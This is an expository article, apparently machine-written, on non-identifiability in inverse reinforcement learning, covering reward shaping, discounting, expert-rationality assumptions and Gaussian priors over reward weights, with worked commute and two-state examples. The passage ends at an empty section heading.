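# Non-identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning and the choice of a Gaussian prior over reward weights

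## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a commuter, a doctor, a robot or a language model. IRL represents the goals as a reward function, which gives each state, action or outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. People solve an informal version of this problem whenever they guess someone's goals from what that person does. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) draws this parallel explicitly. The main difficulty is that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A common response is to start with a Gaussian probability distribution over the candidates and update it using the observed behaviour.

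### The forward problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward is known and the task is to find good behaviour. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a formal description of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose responses depend partly on chance.

Suppose a woman drives to work each morning. The states are the situations she can be in: at home, on a clear motorway, on a jammed motorway, on the river road, or at work. The actions are her choices, and the only one that matters here is whether to leave home by the motorway or the river road. The transitions are the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. The motorway is clear with probability 0.8 and jammed with probability 0.2, while the river road is always the same. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.) She cares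 only about time, so each minute of driving has a reward of −1, which gives −10 for a clear motorway, −30 for a jammed one and −16 for the river road. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay, is 0.9 in this example.

A policy is a rule saying which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each state. Its value in a state s is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

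V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Choosing a road costs her nothing in itself, so the value of setting out by motorway is 0.9 × (0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−30)) = −12.6. The river road comes to 0.9 × (−16) = −14.4. These two figures are Q-values, written Q*(s, a): the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state, which here means the motorway.

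### Turning the problem round

Now suppose a neighbour sees her take the river road on most mornings. Under the reward above, she is making the same mistake each time. It seems more likely that the reward is wrong and that she likes the river.

Stuart Russell posed the general problem in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as using measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment to determine the reward function the agent is optimising. In a decision process, the observer sees states and actions, knows or estimates the transitions, usually assumes a discount factor, and infers the reward. Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that a log of states, actions and next states contains no rewards. Kang's examples include economists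 who watch workers choose between job offers and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots.

The part assumed known may be wrong. If the driver mistakenly believes that the motorway jams half the time, she expects the trip to take 20 minutes by motorway and 16 by the river road, so the river road is the right choice even if she cares only about time. A neighbour who assumes that the driver knows the true odds will wrongly infer that she likes the scenery. Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust (2026) describe it as a strong assumption in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

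### Why not simply copy the behaviour

To drive as she does, the neighbour could skip the reward and learn a direct map from states to actions, which is called behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the standard objection with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A robot that clones the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction and may fail at junctions the expert never visited, whereas one that has learned to prefer higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

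*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) shows the same advantage at a large scale. The states are road segments, the permitted transitions are turns, and the demonstrations are users' trips, which trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. One learned reward works for every destination, whereas a table of actions would need an entry for each combination of road and destination. The learned reward improved route accuracy, measured against the routes travellers took, by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers.

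The case for inferring the reward is even stronger when the environment changes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so past behaviour alone gives almost no evidence about what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax, then computed how owners with the same preferences would behave under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust also cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged ant. A policy trained by imitation failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of the legs, while a reward learned from the same kind of demonstration let the ant develop a new, crawling gait.

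Sometimes the goal of IRL is to learn the reward itself. Developers train a language model in several rounds, and the finished system contains no readable statement of what it has come to favour. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses IRL to infer what a model favours. It treats each exchange as a single-step decision process, in which the prompt is the state and the model's response is the action.

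How much it matters to get the reward right depends on which of these uses is intended. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. An inaccurate reward can therefore be good enough for imitating the expert in the same environment. This guarantee doesn't extend to an economist predicting the effect of a new tax or an auditor reporting what a model is pursuing.

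### Linear rewards

A separate reward for every road in a country, or for every possible paragraph, would be hopeless to estimate. Most work therefore describes each outcome by a short list of measured properties, its features φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R = θᵀφ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The numbers θ are the reward weights, and inferring the reward now means inferring θ. For the commute, let φ₁ be the expected minutes and let φ₂ be 1 for a riverside route and 0 otherwise. The motorway has features (14, 0) and the river road (16, 1). A driver with weights (−1, 3) gives the motorway −14 and the river road −13, and so prefers the river. (The discount of 0.9 multiplies both routes alike, so it can be dropped from here on.)

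The choice depends only on the difference between the two roads' features. This difference, Δφ, is the features of the chosen road minus those of the rejected one. Here it is (2, 1), because the river road takes two minutes longer and its river feature is higher by one. The advantage of the river road is θᵀΔφ = 2θ₁ + θ₂, which is 1 for this driver. The same calculation applies to long sequences of decisions, because the value of a policy is the weights multiplied by the discounted sum of features the policy is expected to collect.

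This simplification requires someone to choose the features. If the driver takes the river road because she drops a child at a school there, and no feature records the school, the method will overestimate the weight she puts on scenery.

### Two models of the expert

To infer the weights from the expert's choices, the observer also needs a model of how the expert turns rewards into actions. "Expert" is the usual name for the observed agent, whether or not it is skilled.

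The simpler view is that the expert is perfectly optimal. Every observed choice then gives an inequality in which the chosen option is worth at least as much as any alternative. After seeing the driver take the river road one morning, the neighbour can infer that 2θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 0, which rules out half of all possible weights but does not rank the rest. Gammelli and colleagues note that θ = 0 satisfies every such inequality, since an agent with zero weights values all options equally. The view is also brittle, because if the driver takes the motorway just once, the opposite inequality must hold too, and the only weights left are those that make her indifferent between the two roads.

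Most current work assumes noisy choice instead. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The inverse temperature α says how sharply choices follow differences in reward. Ramachandran and Amir, who used this rule, read α as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. With only two options and one step, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

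P(chosen over rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθᵀΔφ))

The function on the right is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For the driver with weights (−1, 3), it gives the river road a probability of 0.52 when α is 0.1, 0.73 when α is 1 and 0.99 when α is 5. As α grows without limit, the noisy expert becomes the perfect one. If the driver occasionally takes the motorway, that is now mild evidence about her weights rather than a contradiction.

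### Two literatures, one problem

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* traces inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kálmán, who studied it in 1964 as "inverse optimal control". Economists developed the idea separately. Daniel McFadden published a statistical model of single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to people who look ahead, founding the field of dynamic discrete choice. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to estimate such models without re-solving the whole decision problem for every candidate reward.

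In machine learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell followed up Russell's 1998 statement with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2000. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, found that the set was large, and identified this degeneracy as a key issue. They proposed choosing a reward from the set that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. This gives one answer, but the observed behaviour doesn't favour it over the other rewards in the set.

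Unlike Ramachandran and Amir, the economists assume that the driver always takes the best option. Her choices look random to the observer, who can't see everything that makes an option best on a given day, such as an errand or a mood. A third account, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that the agent places some value on randomness itself. Kang proves that the economists' model and the maximum-entropy one, with matching scales, imply the same policy and the same distribution of observed data, so behavioural data cannot show which is true. The economists had also encountered degeneracy, which they call the identification problem.

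### Bayes' rule and the Gaussian

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proposed to stop looking for a single reward and to compute a probability for each candidate. The tool is Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The prior p(θ) is the distribution over weights before any behaviour is observed. The choice model gives the likelihood p(D | θ), which is the probability of the observed behaviour D if the weights are θ. The posterior p(θ | D) is the distribution over weights after observing D, and p(D) is a constant that makes the posterior integrate to one.

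Suppose the neighbour considers only two possibilities, weights (−1, 0) for a driver who cares only about time and (−1, 3) for one who also likes the river, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. With α = 1, the first driver takes the river road with probability 0.12 and the second with probability 0.73. After the neighbour sees the driver take the river road one morning, the posterior probability of the second possibility is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86. After two such mornings, it is 0.97.

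In practice, a weight can take any value in a continuous range, so the prior has to cover that range, and the usual choice is a Gaussian. For a single weight, this is a bell curve centred on its mean, with a variance that measures its spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and about 95% of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean. For two weights, a Gaussian needs two means, two variances and a covariance. The covariance is positive if the weights tend to be above or below their means together, and negative if one tends to be above its mean when the other is below. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it.

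Covariance matters because choices depend on combinations of weights. The variance of the driver's 2θ₁ + θ₂ is four times the variance of θ₁, plus the variance of θ₂, plus four times their covariance. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0, the total is 5. If the covariance is −0.8, it is 1.8. The neighbour is then much surer about which road the driver will take, though no surer about either weight.

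The simplest Gaussian prior is the isotropic zero-mean prior N(0, σ₀²I). Each weight has mean zero and variance σ₀², and the covariance between any two weights is zero. With two weights, the lines of equal probability density are circles around the origin. Bou and colleagues use this prior for their language models and describe it as an initial belief that "no feature is more important than any other".

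A third driver has weights (−2, 5). She dislikes delay twice as much as the driver with weights (−1, 3) and likes the river more, but her 2θ₁ + θ₂ is also 1, so she takes the river road with exactly the same probability. Observing a thousand mornings at this one fork would leave the prior odds between the two drivers unchanged. The isotropic Gaussian favours (−1, 3) only because that point is closer to zero. Anyone who uses this prior therefore needs to know which weights the behaviour cannot distinguish and how the Gaussian distributes probability among them.

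## Find the reward functions that the behaviour cannot tell apart

The drivers with weights (−1, 3) and (−2, 5) take the river road equally often at one fork, but their choices would differ at a fork with a longer detour. Other pairs of reward functions cannot be told apart even when the observer knows exactly what the agent does in every state. Reward functions are non-identifiable when they predict the same observed behaviour, because no amount of such data can then tell them apart.

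A world with two states, A and B, is small enough to check by hand. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying in B earns a reward of 1, every other action earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that starts in B and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there collects 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best policy is to go to B and stay there, and the observer has to infer the reward from that policy.

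### Zero rewards, constants and units

The observer could conclude that the agent is indifferent, with a reward of zero (or of 3) everywhere, just as zero weights fitted every choice of road. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer can never rule out this explanation by watching a perfectly optimal agent in more environments. No algorithm can get every case right, because an indifferent agent can act exactly like one that wants to be in B. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

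This difficulty arises only with a perfectly optimal expert. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent with constant rewards in this world picks both actions equally often, so a steady preference for B is evidence that the rewards are not constant.

Adding the same constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value, which is 10c here, and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every value by that number, which also preserves the ranking. Amin and Singh prove that neither change affects the optimal policies in any environment, and they compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents. They normalize rewards by subtracting the smallest reward and dividing by the range, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

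Adding a constant to the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged only if the agent cannot affect how long the task lasts. If a commuter earned a large enough bonus for every minute on the road, she would do best never to arrive. The scale of the reward also affects behaviour once choices are noisy. With α = 1, doubling a driver's weights from (−1, 3) to (−2, 6) raises the probability that she takes the river road from 0.73 to 0.88. Halving α brings it back to 0.73. An observer can therefore infer only the product αθ from her choices, and can't determine the scale of the reward without knowing α.

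### What a perfectly optimal expert reveals

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the exact condition for a reward that depends only on the state to fit a perfectly optimal expert. Let R be the vector of rewards for each state, P the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and Pₐ the matrix for an agent that always takes action a. The values under the observed policy satisfy V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R.

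The rest of the derivation, which Oh sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, takes one step. The agent collects the same reward in a state whatever it does there. The observed action is therefore the best one exactly when it leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to, which means PV ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

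where the inequality must hold in every state.

These inequalities have many solutions because each one rules out only the rewards on one side of a boundary, and every boundary passes through R = 0. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at zero.

The set is larger still if the reward can depend on the action too. The two-state world then has four unknown rewards, and the observed policy imposes only two conditions on them:

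0.1 R(A, move) + 0.9 R(B, stay) − R(A, stay) ≥ 0

1.9 R(B, stay) − 0.9 R(A, move) − R(B, move) ≥ 0

The first left-hand side is the Q-value of moving minus that of staying in A, and the second is the Q-value of staying minus that of moving in B. The original reward gives 0.9 and 1.9. An agent that earns 100 for staying in B and 80 for staying in A also satisfies both conditions, giving 10 and 190, although it likes A nearly as much as B. An agent that earns 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for any other action satisfies them too, as if it valued following the policy for its own sake.

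### Potential shaping

Some of these alternatives survive even when the observer knows the size of each advantage. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing its optimal policies. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for every step. This is potential shaping. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

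[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels against −γΦ(s₁), and later pairs cancel in the same way, leaving −Φ(s₀). The total from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to act differently. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. With γ = 0.9, for example, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward.

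In the two-state world, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5. The new rewards are:

| Action | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

Staying in B forever is now worth 0.5/0.1 = 5, and moving there from A is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Waiting one step in A first is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and leaving B and coming back is worth −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1. The advantages of the observed actions are still 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B. The best policy under both reward tables is to go to B and stay, but the second table seems to describe an agent that likes moving to B and dislikes leaving it.

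### What a noisy expert reveals

If the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and α, two reward functions on states and actions give a noisy expert the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ only by potential shaping.

To prove this, let V(s) be the value the expert computes from the Q-values in state s. For the Boltzmann expert, V(s) is the largest of those Q-values. For the maximum-entropy expert, it is (1/α) log Σ exp(αQ(s, a)), a smooth version of the maximum. In both cases, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state, and subtracting the same number from every Q-value in a state subtracts that number from V(s).

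Suppose that R₁ and R₂ produce the same choice probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is α times the difference in their Q-values, so the two rewards imply the same differences within each state. Their Q-values can then differ only by one number per state: Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s), and hence V₂(s) = V₁(s) − Φ(s). Solving for the reward gives

R₂(s, a) = Q₂(s, a) − γE[V₂(s′)]

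= Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) − γE[V₁(s′)] + γE[Φ(s′)]

= R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

which is R₁ with shaping. In the other direction, if R₂ is a shaped version of R₁, then Q₁ − Φ satisfies the equation for R₂'s Q-values. That equation has only one solution, and Φ(s) cancels out of the choice probabilities because it is the same for every action in the state.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved a result of this kind for the economists' model in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved one for the maximum-entropy expert in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Kang presents both results in one notation, with the opposite sign for Φ, which makes no difference because Φ is arbitrary. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

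Cao and colleagues state their theorem in a form that makes the freedom explicit. Take the observed policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is exactly one reward for which π is the expert's policy and v is its value function:

R(s, a) = (1/α) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The behaviour gives no direct information about v. If the observer sets v to zero everywhere, the reward for an action is its log-probability divided by α, and the expert appears not to care about the future. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume that the expert is short-sighted in this way.

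They also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts, leaving n numbers free, one for each state. The two-state world has four unknown rewards and two facts. With α = 1, a Boltzmann expert with the original reward moves out of A with probability 0.71 and stays in B with probability 0.87. From these probabilities the observer can calculate the advantages, 0.9 and 1.9, which turn the two inequalities into equations. These equations exclude the agent that earns 80 in A and 100 in B, but neither they nor more observations of the same kind can exclude the shaped reward. To do that, the observer needs something else, such as a convention that fixes one action's reward in every state, or the same expert's behaviour in a sufficiently different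 environment.

### When the environment changes

The shaped reward does no harm as long as the world stays the same. Suppose the move from A starts to fail nine times in ten, leaving the agent where it was, and someone uses the two reward tables unchanged to plan for the new conditions.

With the original table, staying in B is still worth 10. The value of A, where the agent keeps trying to move, solves

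V(A) = 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × V(A))

so 0.19 V(A) = 0.9 and V(A) is about 4.7. Leaving B would be worth 0.9 × 4.7 = 4.3, well below 10, and the agent stays.

With the shaped table, consider the plan of moving whenever possible, in B as well as in A:

V(A) = 4.5 + 0.9 × (0.1 × V(B) + 0.9 × V(A))

V(B) = −5 + 0.9 × V(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.109 V(A) = 4.05, so V(A) is about 37.2 and V(B) about 28.4. Leaving B at once is therefore worth 28.4, while staying forever is worth 5 and staying for one step before leaving is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 28.4 = 26.1. Waiting in A is worth 0.9 × 37.2 = 33.4, less than the 37.2 from trying to move. The best plan is to leave B and keep retrying the move from A. Under the original reward, this plan earns nothing because the agent never stays in B.

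The entry of 4.5 for the move from A causes the problem. It was calculated as 0.9 × 5, the discounted potential of B, when the agent was certain to reach B. Now the agent reaches B one time in ten, so the correct shaping term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45. The table still gives a reward of 4.5 for every attempt, and the rewards from the many failed attempts add up to more than the penalty of 5 for leaving B.

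One could avoid this by attaching rewards to outcomes, so that the agent receives 4.5 when it arrives in B and 0 when the move fails. Shaping in that form preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. But the observer would have to know the reward for a failed move, and no move ever failed in the original world.

### States and outcomes that never occur

This last gap comes from what Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the reward may depend on the next state, the agent's planning uses only its average over the possible next states. Raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another therefore leaves every Q-value unchanged, as long as the average stays the same. The reward for a transition that cannot happen under the current dynamics can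 take any value, such as −1,000 or 1,000 for a failed move from A, because an outcome with probability zero contributes nothing to the average.

A state that the expert could visit but doesn't is a little more informative. Suppose the two-state world has a third state, C, which the agent can reach from B by a move that earns nothing, and where it would then collect c per step forever. An optimal expert with the original reward stays in B, so 10 ≥ 0.9 × c/0.1, and c is at most 1.11. There is no lower bound on c, so C could be almost as attractive as B or far worse.

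Records of actual trips leave the reward even less certain, because they don't show what the expert would do in states it didn't visit. Amin and Singh count a reward as fitting such a record if the missing actions can be filled in so that the whole policy is optimal. A noisy expert takes every action with some probability, so its rare detours eventually supply the missing actions, but this may take a long time. With α = 1, the expert chooses an action whose Q-value is 10 below that of its only alternative about once in 22,000 choices.

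### Which ambiguities are harmless

Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether an ambiguity matters for a particular use of the reward. They represent the data source as a function f, which takes the true reward and returns what the observer would see with unlimited data, and the application as a function g, which takes a reward and returns what the user wants from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if rewards with the same f always have the same g.

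For the noisy expert in the two-state world, f returns the choice probabilities. The test succeeds if g returns an optimal policy for the same world, because all the rewards that fit are shaped versions of one another. It fails if g returns an optimal policy for the world with the faulty move. It also fails for an auditor who wants to report what the agent values, because the reward for moving out of A could be 0 or 4.5.

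The same reasoning gives the following results for a task that never ends, with γ and α known:

| Change to the reward | Optimal policy, same dynamics | Noisy expert's choices, same dynamics | Optimal policy, new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every reward | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply every reward by a positive number | Same | Can differ | Same |
| Apply potential shaping and average it into a state–action table | Same | Same | Can differ |
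| Change rewards for transitions that cannot happen | Same | Same | Can differ |

Skalse and colleagues also prove that further processing never removes an ambiguity. If two rewards have identical Q-values, anything computed from those Q-values, including a Boltzmann expert's policy, is identical for both. They contrast their approach with the more common one of adding assumptions until only one reward fits. A Gaussian prior is such an assumption, and a user who adopts it without running the test may not notice that the answer comes from the prior.

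### When the agent discounts differently

The results for the noisy expert assume that the discount factor is known, and a mistake about it can be as damaging as a change in the dynamics. Shaping the original reward with Φ(B) = −5 instead of 5 gives 0 for staying in A, −4.5 for moving to B, 1.5 for staying in B and 5 for leaving it. At γ = 0.9, this reward again implies the same behaviour as the original. But suppose someone uses it to plan for an agent with γ = 0.5. Staying in B forever is worth 1.5/0.5 = 3, while leaving and then staying in A is worth 5. Moving from A to B and straight back is worth −4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = −2, which is worse than staying in A. The best policy under the shaped reward is therefore to leave B and avoid it, whereas under the original reward an agent with γ = 0.5 would still go to B and stay there.

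People may not have a constant discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with the example of a gym. The reward is −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefit. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. Once the agent owns the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

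An observer then has to decide what sort of hyperbolic agent this is. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naïve agent buys it but doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise and never buys. With exponential discounting, where the weight is γᵗ, all three would act alike.

Skalse and Abate define noisy versions of these agents and study environments in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. For the naïve and sophisticated agents, the choice probabilities again determine the Q-values up to one number per state, as in ordinary shaping. There is no longer a simple formula for the shaped reward, but one can compute it by working backwards from the end of the episode. (They leave an exact account of the resolute agent open.)

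Their more worrying result is about using the inferred reward with a different discount function. It requires only that the agent can influence the chance of reaching at least one non-terminal state, which holds in nearly every environment. If the two discount functions give different relative weights to the next step, then for any true reward there is another that fits the observed behaviour equally well but implies different behaviour under the second function. The problem still arises in some environments if the functions agree on the next step but differ later within the possible length of an episode. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 are one such pair. An adviser who wants to recommend what a hyperbolic discounter would choose with consistent preferences generally can't learn enough from watching that person's behaviour.

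### When the expert's rationality is unknown

A wrong discount function is one of many possible mistakes about how an agent turns rewards into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who assumes nothing about this link. They call the link, including the agent's biases and errors, a planner. It is a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the full policy π and looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

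Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. A commuter who takes the river road may love the river and plan well, hate it and plan terribly, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. Watching her longer doesn't help, because the observer can already predict everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy an assistant adopts on her behalf, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

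The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and argue that it favours the wrong pairs. They give three degenerate examples:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
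- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Any pair that fits will yield π after one short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs consist of π plus a few lines of code, so they come close to the minimum in any reasonable programming language. ("Reasonable" matters here, because someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name.)

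The argument also requires the pair that people would recognise as correct to be clearly more complex than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give supporting reasons. A correct pair would have to record the size of every human bias, while the degenerate pairs contain no such detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so a correct pair seems to need information that the policy doesn't contain.

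This half of the argument is weaker. A correct pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce a policy that is also very complex. If human behaviour comes from something like a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for π might contain that planner and reward. The degenerate pairs, which include π, would then be slightly longer than the correct one. The argument may also apply too broadly. A physicist could likewise put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty, yet simplicity seems to work well in physics.

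A fair answer to the physics comparison is that a physicist with a perfect record of what happens in every experiment has most of what physics is for, whereas an assistant that can predict a person perfectly still doesn't know which of the person's actions are mistakes. What people say about themselves, such as "I should be exercising", is also behaviour, and using it as evidence requires an assumption about when people are truthful and right about themselves. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward, though it remains unproved that simplicity selects a degenerate pair.

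Preferring simpler explanations helps even less when the signs of both the planner and the reward are reversed. If a planner p with reward R fits the behaviour, so does the reward −R with a planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this pair is about as simple as the original. The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry. Its probabilities depend only on the product αθᵀΔφ, so a driver with weights (1, −3) and α = −1, who tends to take the road she likes less, has the same choice probabilities as one with weights (−1, 3) and α = 1. The isotropic Gaussian prior gives θ and −θ the same density, so choosing between them requires the assumption that α is positive, meaning that people more often choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they cannot be derived from observation alone.

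## Find the feature weights that the data leave undetermined

Writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few features removes some of these ambiguities, because such a sum can't reproduce every table of rewards. In the two-state world, let φ₁ be 1 when the agent stays in B, let φ₂ be 1 when it moves in either direction, and let each be 0 otherwise. The original reward then has weights (1, 0). The shaped reward gave 4.5 for moving to B and −5 for leaving it, which no weights can produce because the two moves have the same feature values and so must get the same reward.

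The ambiguity returns if moving to B and leaving B have separate features. A noisy expert would then behave the same if the weights for staying in B, moving to B and leaving B changed by −0.5, 4.5 and −5, because these changes add exactly the shaping term. One can find such changes with linear algebra. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) writes the rewards that fit a noisy expert as the solutions of a linear system, and uses a matrix with one column per feature to turn weights into rewards.

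Using a single feature for both moves settles the question only by assuming that the agent cares equally about moving in either direction.

### The cone of weights for an optimal expert

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy is expected to collect:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A policy π with feature expectations μ(π) has value θᵀμ(π), so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can imitate an expert without recovering the reward. If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, the two policies differ in value by at most ε for every θ of length 1 or less.

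With the original two features, an agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there collects φ₂ once and φ₁ on every later step, so its feature expectations are (9, 1). If it starts in B, they are (10, 0). To test whether this policy is optimal, compare each of its actions with the alternative. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put Ng and Russell's condition in this form:

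θᵀ(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here a is the policy's action in state s, b is any other action, and μ(s, a) is what the agent collects if it takes a and then follows the policy. Waiting one step in A gives 0.9 × (9, 1) = (8.1, 0.9). Leaving B and coming back gives (0, 1) + 0.9 × (9, 1) = (8.1, 1.9). The conditions are therefore

0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ ≥ 0

1.9θ₁ − 1.9θ₂ ≥ 0

If θ₁ is 1, θ₂ can be anywhere between −9 and 1, so the agent may strongly dislike moving or like it as much as staying in B. As with whole reward functions, the solutions form a cone with its tip at zero, which in this case is a wedge. The cone is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two solutions. Each policy has its own cone, so a prior over weights also assigns a probability to each policy being optimal.

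For a noisy expert, whose choice probabilities turn these inequalities into equations, the only solution is (1, 0).

The size of the cone can be a misleading measure of what remains unknown. If the agent in B sometimes stays and sometimes leaves, an observer who assumes perfect optimality is left with only the line θ₁ = θ₂, which has no area. Brown and Niekum point out that an earlier algorithm, which measured uncertainty by volume, would stop at this point with an uncertainty of zero.

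The size of the cone also depends on the kind of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with choices between pairs of trajectories, assuming an expert who makes no mistakes. With five queries of each kind in a small gridworld, demonstrations left a smaller set of possible weights, because each demonstration gives many inequalities and each comparison gives only one. With unlimited data, comparisons left the smaller set, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones.

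### Undetermined directions in pairwise choices

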